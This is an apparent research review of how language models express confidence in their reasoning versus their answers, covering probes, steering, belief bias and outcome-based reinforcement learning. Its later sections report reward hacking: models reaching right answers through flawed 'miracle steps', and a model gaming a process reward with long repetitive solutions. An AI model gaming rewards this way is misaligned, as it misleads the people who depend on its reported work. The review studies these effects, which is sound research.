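Theron had also suspected that a model might lose confidence at an error and then quickly regain it, hiding the problem. The test found no sign of this, but the evidence was limited because the four models produced only 53 such drops in confidence, 44 of them from Llama.

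### Whether the models fail to notice or fail to say

A model that writes "100%" after every step will get an AUROC of 0.5 whatever it has computed internally. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters similarly give near-maximum confidence in their answers more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than these stated confidences do. So the models in Theron's study might have had some information about their errors that their stated percentages didn't reflect.

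Theron considers two other explanations. The models might be too weak to check the mathematics, although Phi-4 was much better at solving the problems than the other three and no better at flagging its errors. Or the models might continue from each step they have just written as if it were correct. Theron recommends testing this by showing a model its own unfinished solution in a new conversation and asking whether it contains an error, but didn't run the experiment.

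### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

Theron then tested whether the models could use low confidence figures if they had them. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. A parallel test did the same after correct steps. In half the runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if the on-track figure fell below 50%.

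The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer when the figures were 10% instead of 95%.

| Model | After an error | After an error, told to re-examine | After a correct step | After a correct step, told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.3 | +15.0 | −3.5 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +10.2 | +15.9 | −13.0 | −22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.7 | +2.5 | −7.6 | −11.0 |
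| Phi-4 | +22.5 | +35.0 | −18.1 | −9.1 |

Theron concludes that models fail to correct errors mainly because they don't detect them. The models rarely expressed doubt at an error, but they corrected more errors when the text contained doubt. This fits what Tyen and colleagues found, even though the models here weren't explicitly told that the step was wrong.

With the 10% figures and the instruction to re-examine, though, the models reached the right answer only 9.4% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 42% to 61% for their original attempts on the same pool of problems. The problems chosen for the repair test may have been harder than average, but starting again might often work better than trying to repair a known error.

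The models were also poor at telling whether the doubt was justified. Theron counted continuations containing words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate". When told to re-examine low-confidence work, Llama used them in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. The models seem to have responded more to the confidence score they were shown than to the mathematics, although they usually still reached the right answer after a correct step.

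An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore has to be fairly accurate. For Llama with the instruction to re-examine, an accurate flag gains 15.9 points and a false one loses 22.8, so at least 59% of flags must be accurate for the monitor to help. The threshold is 81% for Mistral and about 21% for Phi-4, though Phi-4's loss on correct steps was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The risk of a false alarm also grows with each step. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of interrupting a solution at least once in its first five correct steps.

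### Right answers that contain an error

Theron's counts also show that these models sometimes reached right answers by flawed reasoning. The reasoning contained an error in 34 of Qwen's 709 right answers (4.8%), 120 of Llama's 733 (16.4%), 72 of Mistral's 508 (14.2%) and 5 of Phi-4's 102 (4.9%). These rates cover only problems that each model sometimes fails, and would probably be lower if they included the problems it always solves.

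Some of these errors may be false alarms by the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which wrongly flagged 3 of 100 sound solutions on ProcessBench. At that rate, about 20 of the 34 solutions it flagged among Qwen's right answers would be false alarms, but the same rate can't explain the 120 it flagged among Llama's. Theron checked 30 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 28, but all 30 came from solutions with wrong answers.

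The cleanest test of reasoning confidence would compare the 231 flawed solutions with right answers to sound solutions of the same problems. Theron doesn't make this comparison, but reports that the AUROC within each position stays at 0.56 or below when the 231 are left out. Nearly every figure is close to 100%, so the comparison would probably have shown little.

Theron warns that the results may not apply to much larger models or to models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The problems were also ordinary school mathematics, where a single wrong step is easier to define than in a legal or medical argument.

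### Reasoning models and stated doubt

Models trained to write long reasoning give more informative confidence in their answers. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models built on the same base. On AIME competition problems, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.695 for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.813 for a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and 0.928 for a version then trained further with reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC was about 0.61 for all three.

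*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the improvement to the models' "slow thinking". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models. Across all the models tested, however, stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct.

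These results concern confidence in the conclusion. The AIME test also pooled repeated attempts at only 60 questions, so some of the high AUROC may come from recognizing which problems were hard.

Reasoning models also express doubt as they go, with phrases such as "maybe" and "wait". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this language matches the models' internal confidence. A separate model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the model's internal confidence in the step in three ways:

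- from the probabilities of the tokens in the step
- from token probabilities combined with the model's internal activations, with some of the confidence carried over from earlier steps
- by having the model continue ten times from the same point and counting how many continuations agreed with the original step

A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between how decisive it sounds and the internal estimate. If a step scores 0.9 for decisiveness and the internal estimate is 0.6, its faithfulness is 0.7.

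Reasoning models got moderate scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. But how decisively a step was worded was only loosely related to the model's internal confidence in it. Across steps, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.445 with the first internal estimate of confidence, 0.210 with the second and 0.163 with the third. The three estimates often disagreed about the same reasoning, so it isn't obvious which of them, if any, the wording should match.

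Gani and colleagues found that training on long reasoning worsened the match between a model's internal confidence and how decisively it wrote. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version wrote much more hesitantly than its internal confidence would suggest. Average decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while internal confidence went from 0.91 to 0.93 when estimated from activations and from 0.91 to 0.82 when estimated from token probabilities. Prompts designed to make models express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference.

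A model can express its confidence accurately even when its reasoning is wrong. Suppose a model working on the pencil problem writes "12 × 15 = 170" without hedging and would write the same thing every time. Its language would match its internal confidence, but the step would still be wrong. Gani and colleagues show that a hedge in the written reasoning is a poor guide to what the model computed, but they didn't measure whether hedges or internal confidence change when a step is wrong.

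Whether a model checks its work can also depend on things unrelated to the reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took nearly finished reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model ended its reasoning immediately in 21% of cases. When 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem, it did so in 46%, and it wrote "wait" about half as often. The reasoning was the same in both conditions, so its quality alone can't explain why the model checked itself more without the Shakespeare.

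### How confidence grows during reasoning

If reasoning worked as a check on the answer, confidence should rise more when the reasoning leads to a right answer than when it leads to a wrong one. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. They cut off the reasoning in complete solutions to visual mathematics problems at successive points. At each point, they calculated the probability that the model would give the same final answer if it had to answer immediately.

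That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers measured this only in a model prompted to reason step by step, but the token probabilities of a version trained to reason were also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones than those of the ordinary model answering without reasoning.

Their explanation is that the reasoning reveals the answer before the model states it. Once a student has written "strike out the sixes, leaving 1 over 4", anyone can predict that the answer will be 1/4. The answer is just as predictable after the student strikes out the threes in 13/34. A token probability at this point mostly measures whether the answer follows from the text, which is different from both conclusion confidence and reasoning confidence.

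To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probabilities. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. On general-knowledge questions about images, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer raised it to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

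Hiding the answer helped much less on the mathematics problems. It raised the score from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a derivation can determine its result without stating it, but it leaves most of the drop in score unexplained.

Agreement between several independent attempts became a better measure when models reasoned. On the mathematics problems, its score rose from 0.345 to 0.684. Each attempt has its own reasoning, so a mistake in one doesn't make the others' answers predictable.

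### Rereading one's own reasoning

A model might do better at noticing errors if it reviewed its solution after finishing it. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had reasoning models answer a question and state their confidence. In a new session, they showed the model its earlier reasoning and asked again how confident it was in the answer. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to look for flaws, and the flaw-finding prompt with the earlier confidence figure removed.

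In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence. When it reread its reasoning, it wrote that the reasoning depended on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

On average across the three models, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse and the two critical prompts made it better, especially on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. All three models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

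Better calibration doesn't show that the models found flaws in their reasoning. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer and right half the time. A prompt that makes it lower every rating by 30 points will cut its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.10, even if it never reads the reasoning. To show that rereading detects bad reasoning, Mei and colleagues would need to find that confidence falls further when the reasoning is flawed. They report calibration errors, which don't measure that difference, and they asked the models only about their confidence in the answer.

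*Beyond Calibration* offers a rough, related check. Annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by whether the model had lacked knowledge, invented it, or reasoned badly. The level of a model's confidence was a better indicator of the type of failure than the change in its confidence from before solving to after. If models noticed when they reasoned badly, one might expect the change to be the better indicator.

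Models also judge their own work more leniently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, models correctly gave the user's version a confidence near zero but gave their own version up to 60%. Presenting a model's reasoning as someone else's might therefore make its review more critical.

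Asking in a separate call doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave reasoning models the question, their earlier answer and their reasoning, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models' confidence followed their commitment to the answer more closely than its correctness.

### Asking for both confidences

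A search of research papers found no study that clearly asks one model for its confidence in both its reasoning and its conclusion on the same solutions. Theron's on-track figure is the closest match for confidence in reasoning, but the models never gave a separate figure for the final answer. In one of their prompts, Mei and colleagues asked for confidence in each step as well as in the answer, but their main results score only the answer. *CALIBER* elicits two figures, but both are about the answer.

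*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) examines models' confidence in their explanations. When researchers asked for this confidence directly, models nearly always gave 100%, and the average was 94.46%. Scores this high leave almost no room for confidence in the explanation to differ from confidence in the conclusion.

For a well-calibrated model, the difference between confidence in the final answer and confidence in the reasoning should equal the share of all solutions that are false positives. In Theron's data, that share is about 3% for Qwen (34 of 1,168) and 9% for Llama (120 of 1,326). A researcher could look for gaps of this size by adding a question about the final answer to Theron's prompt. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared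 with 61.1% for reasoning models. Even a model that could distinguish the two kinds of confidence might therefore round away a 3-point difference.

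## Does a model represent validity separately from truth?

People also find it hard to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often accept an invalid syllogism (a syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion) if they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias.

Language models have the same bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, wrote 1,280 syllogisms and tested ten open models on 30% of them. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion. The table gives an example of each combination of validity and truth, with the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones.

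| | Example | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, true conclusion** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 98.7% |
| **Valid, false conclusion** | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| **Invalid, true conclusion** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 86.6% |
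| **Invalid, false conclusion** | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0% | 100% |

To measure the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues take the model's accuracy *A* on each group and calculate a "content effect":

½ × [*A*(valid, true) − *A*(valid, false) + *A*(invalid, false) − *A*(invalid, true)]

For Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, this score is the average of 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, or 0.348, so the model answers "valid" about 35 percentage points more often when the conclusion is true. The score would be 1 if the model's verdicts depended only on whether the conclusion was true, and 0 if the conclusion's truth made no difference.

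All ten models were biased when they had to answer immediately, with bias scores from 0.063 to 0.418. Written reasoning reduced the bias in nine of them. The score fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B.

### The validity and plausibility directions

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model gave its verdict. They averaged these activations over the syllogisms the model called valid, then subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid". They computed a "plausibility" vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements were true or false.

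Steering means adding a vector like this to a model's activations while it runs. In late layers, adding the validity direction turned nearly all "invalid" verdicts into "valid" ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. Steering with the plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64, averaged over the layers where steering worked well (the paper also gives the lower figure as 0.48). The validity direction was less similar to two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for which of two categories includes the other. Its similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with one control and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

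Steering with the plausibility direction also changed verdicts about validity, and steering with the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts.

Even so, the directions are far from identical. At a similarity of 0.6, moving 10 units along the validity direction means moving 6 units along the plausibility direction and 8 units at right angles to it, so a model could still represent an argument as valid and its conclusion as false. Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts also show that it can distinguish validity from truth. It correctly accepted 61% of the valid syllogisms with false conclusions, and would have rejected them all if it had been judging only truth.

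Some of the overlap may come from the way the researchers computed the directions, because they grouped syllogisms by the model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the four groups in the table were equal in size, 68% of the syllogisms that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages would then partly reflect whether the conclusions were true, as well as any difference in validity. This can't be the whole explanation, because after written reasoning the figures would be 55% and 45%, yet the directions were about as similar as before across the ten models.

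The two directions might also both encode general approval, because "valid" and "true" are both favourable judgements of a claim. The comparison with "harmless", which is also favourable, counts against this explanation, but "harmless" describes a request rather than a claim. A task such as judging whether a sum is correct would be a closer control.

Models whose validity and truth directions were more similar tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, after adjusting for whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101. Grouping by verdict could also produce some of this relationship, since a more biased model's verdicts depend more on truth, which makes its validity direction more similar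 to its truth direction.

Written reasoning reduces the bias without making the directions less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not settle why. Perhaps after working through the premises in writing, a model can base its verdict on that text, so its initial assessment of the conclusion matters less.

They also reduced the bias with a corrective vector. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. Without written reasoning, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it still made about as many mistakes, but the mistakes depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. The paper reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives the same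 figure for that model with written reasoning, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models learn to associate validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

### What a probe can show

For longer solutions, researchers have mostly used probes like those described earlier. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to the label. As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the model uses this information. It also doesn't show that the model could report the information if asked.

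The information a probe finds may also be about something other than validity. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, but only because each type came in a different format. An unsuccessful probe is even harder to interpret, because the activations might hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

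The choice of label matters most when training a probe for reasoning confidence. If researchers label whole solutions by whether the final answer is right, the probe estimates confidence in the conclusion, even if they call it reasoning confidence.

### Probes for right answers

Reasoning models often reach several answers to a problem before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split models' reasoning at words such as "wait" and labelled each intermediate answer right or wrong. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at the end of each part. The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9, and their calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 tests. In one model, a tenth of the way to the next answer, a probe could predict with about 65% accuracy whether that answer would be right. The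 best accuracy was 79%.

The models didn't fully use this information. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence in an answer was high enough cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy. But these probes could not have learned from their labels to recognize false positive solutions, because a right answer got the same label however the model reached it.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, say that models "internally detect their own reasoning errors", but their labels record only whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, their probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model's average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.87 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong.

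The probe may have been responding largely to how hard the problems were. In a smaller test, it did almost as well after the first step (0.79) as after the whole solution (0.80), even though it couldn't yet have detected any later mistakes. On 18 problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the probe gave the wrong attempts a higher average error score (0.48) than the correct ones (0.28). But when the researchers used it to choose one of 12 attempts at each problem, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

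A probe may also add little to what a reader could learn from the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict whether the final answer was correct. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

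They then used rollouts to identify wrong solutions in which a single step had ruined a promising attempt, so that the model almost never reached the right answer afterwards. For the larger model, the probe gave at least an even chance of being right to 81% of these solutions, but to only 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at any point. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to score the ruined solutions lower than the rescuable ones. What researchers find in a model therefore depends partly on how they train the probe.

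Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so correctness is held fixed. But the labels come from rollouts, so they measure the chance of success rather than the validity of the steps. Even when judged against these labels, no single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution.

### Probes for correct steps

Other researchers label the individual steps, which is closer to reasoning confidence. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge every step of a solution, then trained a small probe to predict those judgements from the activations. The probe had fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the best process reward models they tested.

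Each method received a score for how well it picked out incorrect steps. Random guessing would score about 0.13 in mathematics. On Qwen3-8B's solutions, the best probe scored 0.498, just below the best process reward model's 0.514. On planning and general-knowledge questions, which neither had been trained on, the probe scored 0.667 and the process reward model 0.595.

The test mixed solutions with right and wrong answers, so a probe could do fairly well by predicting whether the answer was right. The judge also had the correct answer when it labelled the steps, which may have biased its labels in favour of solutions that reached that answer. This probe is also a small neural network that reads every token of a step, so it may compute some things that the model hadn't.

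In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues replaced some components of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts of the model influenced one another as it wrote each reasoning step. They then used a classifier to predict, from the structure of these influences, whether the step was correct.

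| Task | Classifier based on the network of influences | Ordinary linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.925 | 0.542 |
| Logical expressions | 0.759 | 0.529 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.702 | 0.559 |

The figures are AUROCs. The labels record whether steps are correct, and for the first two tasks a program could check them exactly. But Zhao and colleagues don't report separate results for solutions with right answers. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. Trained on arithmetic, it reached only 0.570 on the word problems, so it had probably learned to recognize particular kinds of mistake rather than a general sign that a step is wrong.

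In one case the researchers corrected a model's mistake by switching off a single internal feature associated with multiplication. The model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 instead of adding 7. With the feature off, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. This is good evidence about what caused the mistake, but the model could have a multiplication feature without representing the step as wrong.

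### A bad step with the right answer

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, come closer to isolating a bad step. One of their test items is a very short false positive solution: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They compared it with a version that correctly says "5 + 8 = 13". The answer is right in both, so a model can tell them apart only by noticing something wrong before the answer. Four small models judged both versions correctly in 61% to 99% of such pairs.

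However, the models were mostly checking whether the two numbers matched, not whether the sum was correct. The researchers traced the verdicts to a few attention heads, the components that let a model relate one token to another, which compared the two numbers. When a solution gave 16 both times, all four models had trouble detecting the error, and the smallest general-purpose one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on only about 12% of pairs.

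All four models could give the correct sum every time. Qwen2.5-1.5B compared the two numbers in its middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from later layers, so the model had finished the comparison before it worked out the sum. Copying activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. Without this change, the model computed the information it needed to find the error but didn't use it.

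Such short sums are very different from real solutions. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on VAIR gave the mixed results described earlier for longer solutions with right answers.

### Whether models use what probes find

Steering is one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on a game in which a player combines numbers to reach a target. They computed one direction for whether the target was still within reach and another for whether the final answer would be correct. The two directions were most similar in the attention heads, where their cosine similarity was around 0.5.

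That is close to the similarity between validity and plausibility, but a valid step can still make the target unreachable. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 4 and the target is 24. Adding 2 and 3 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 5 and 4, which can't make 24, whereas multiplying them leaves 6 and 4, which can. The first label is therefore another measure of the chance of success, like the rollout labels used to train process reward models.

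Probes could read both kinds of information from this model, but steering with the directions did not reliably improve its play. In tests that steered the attention heads on 256 problems, the best settings corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. Steering also did little for the larger models that Yuan and colleagues tested, raising accuracy by at most four percentage points. A failed intervention doesn't prove that a model ignores the information, because the intervention may be too crude. When Yuan and colleagues blended activations from a correct solution equally with those from new attempts, the smaller model's output became so incoherent that its accuracy fell to zero.

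There is better evidence that models use information about their answers. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads stopped a model from verifying its answers to a similar number puzzle. Kumaran and colleagues, whose study of confidence on multiple-choice questions appeared earlier, steered Gemma 3 27B while giving it the option not to answer. They subtracted its average activations on 25 questions where it had not been confident from its average activations on 25 where it had. Adding the resulting vector made the model decline fewer questions, and subtracting it made it decline more.

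The model had answered all 50 of those questions correctly, so the vector couldn't simply represent the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers also found that neither the model's stated confidence nor its output probabilities captured all the information about confidence that its activations contained. But these were short factual questions, with no written reasoning for the model to assess.

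### How models compute confidence in an answer

A confident answer could reflect a good estimate of the evidence or just a strong preference. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart using a theory from neuroscience. They gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the internal scores that determine each answer's probability.

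According to the theory, an observer forms a noisy impression of the evidence, chooses the side it favours, and is more confident the further the impression lies from the dividing line. Stronger evidence should therefore make the observer more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones. If one patch has much higher contrast than the other, the impression will usually fall far from the line on the correct side. A wrong choice requires an unusual amount of noise, which will normally push the impression only just past the line.

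Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern on all three visual tasks. The difference in scores predicted which answers were right even among images of similar difficulty, so the model was doing more than recognizing easy questions. The other models tested, including one reasoning model, behaved similarly on these tasks and on a memory task.

On complex visual reasoning problems, the difference in scores still predicted right answers better than difficulty alone, but the full pattern disappeared. For a simple image, the researchers can specify how much evidence supports each answer and what an ideal observer would conclude. They did not have this information for the reasoning problems, so it is unclear whether the models computed confidence differently or the theory's predictions no longer applied.

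## Can training make a model report on its reasoning separately?

Developers usually train reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers regardless of the reasoning steps. This could improve a model's reasoning, because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. It could also reinforce flawed reasoning, because a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps gets the same reward as a sound one. There is evidence for both effects.

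### How rewarding answers changes the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning even though they depend only on the final answer. They analyse GRPO, a common training algorithm in which a model attempts each problem many times. GRPO makes attempts that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

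Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem use valid reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the flawed half reach it 20% of the time. Then 60% of all attempts are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, subtracting the average gives right answers a score of +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. Valid attempts therefore score +0.4, while flawed ones average 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.4. GRPO also divides these scores by their standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. Wen and colleagues prove that training favours valid reasoning whenever it is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, as long as each problem gets enough attempts and some of them fail.

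The proof concerns averages, and each false positive solution in this example still scores +0.4, the same as a valid one. Some kinds of flawed reasoning also reach the right answer more often than others. A shortcut that did so 90% of the time would average +0.3, so training would reinforce it. Wen and colleagues accept that this can occur when a model has learned misleading associations that happen to give right answers. Training also stops favouring valid reasoning once every attempt is right, because no attempt then scores above the average.

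To measure reasoning as well as answers, they adapted a common score called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts reaches the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer and its reasoning are both correct. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four have the right answer but only one of those also has valid reasoning. Three attempts picked at random will include a right answer 83% of the time, but the one with valid reasoning only 30% of the time.

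Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained using outcome rewards. On AIME competition problems, the original model caught up on Pass@K when both had many attempts. The trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, so many of the original model's extra right answers probably came from faulty reasoning. The difference was less clear on easier problems, and training brought no improvement on a set that included many physics questions. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked its judgments by hand only on some of the hardest problems.

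They also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model was getting most of the easier training problems right on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This would be expected if the pressure towards valid reasoning fades as the answers become uniformly right.

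### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the flawed reasoning that remains after this kind of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards, then sorted its false positive solutions into six types with the help of four human annotators.

| Type | Example | Solutions |
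|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing a rule for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the maximum area | 18 |
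| Irrelevant error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

A miracle step suggests that the model got the answer from somewhere other than its derivation. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of false positive.

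The researchers think the model had memorized some answers from its original training text. Luck can't explain much of the result, since 64 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem only about 6% of the time. The problems also weren't easy for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt even with written reasoning. But the model could also have narrowed down the possible answers from features of a problem, and Mang and colleagues call the link to memorization only correlational. Their taxonomy also describes a model after training, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards caused these errors.

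Larger models also reached some right answers by flawed reasoning. The researchers selected 32 problems on which every right answer they had seen from their own model came from flawed reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, 4 of those by flawed reasoning, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of those by flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning would be less common on ordinary problems.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a reward for good reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and a small "rubric reward model" used it to score solutions from 0 to 10. In a test of how well the scores identified false positives, 98.2% of the solutions that scored 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10.

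With the new reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed derivations that leave more room for small slips. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the outcome-trained model found a right answer with valid reasoning for 26.7% of problems, and the rubric-trained model for 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged the solutions, but a comparison with human judgements found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

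### Combining rewards for steps and answers

Process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution, offer another way to reward reasoning. The obvious method is to add the average step score to the outcome reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average. Its accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% when it was trained on outcome rewards alone.

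Their own method, PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which attempts to train on. The model makes more attempts than training needs, and PROF drops the attempts with right answers that have the lowest average step scores. One version also drops the attempts with wrong answers that have the highest average step scores. The reward still depends only on the answer, so a model can't increase its reward just by padding its solution. Accuracy rose to 51.7%.

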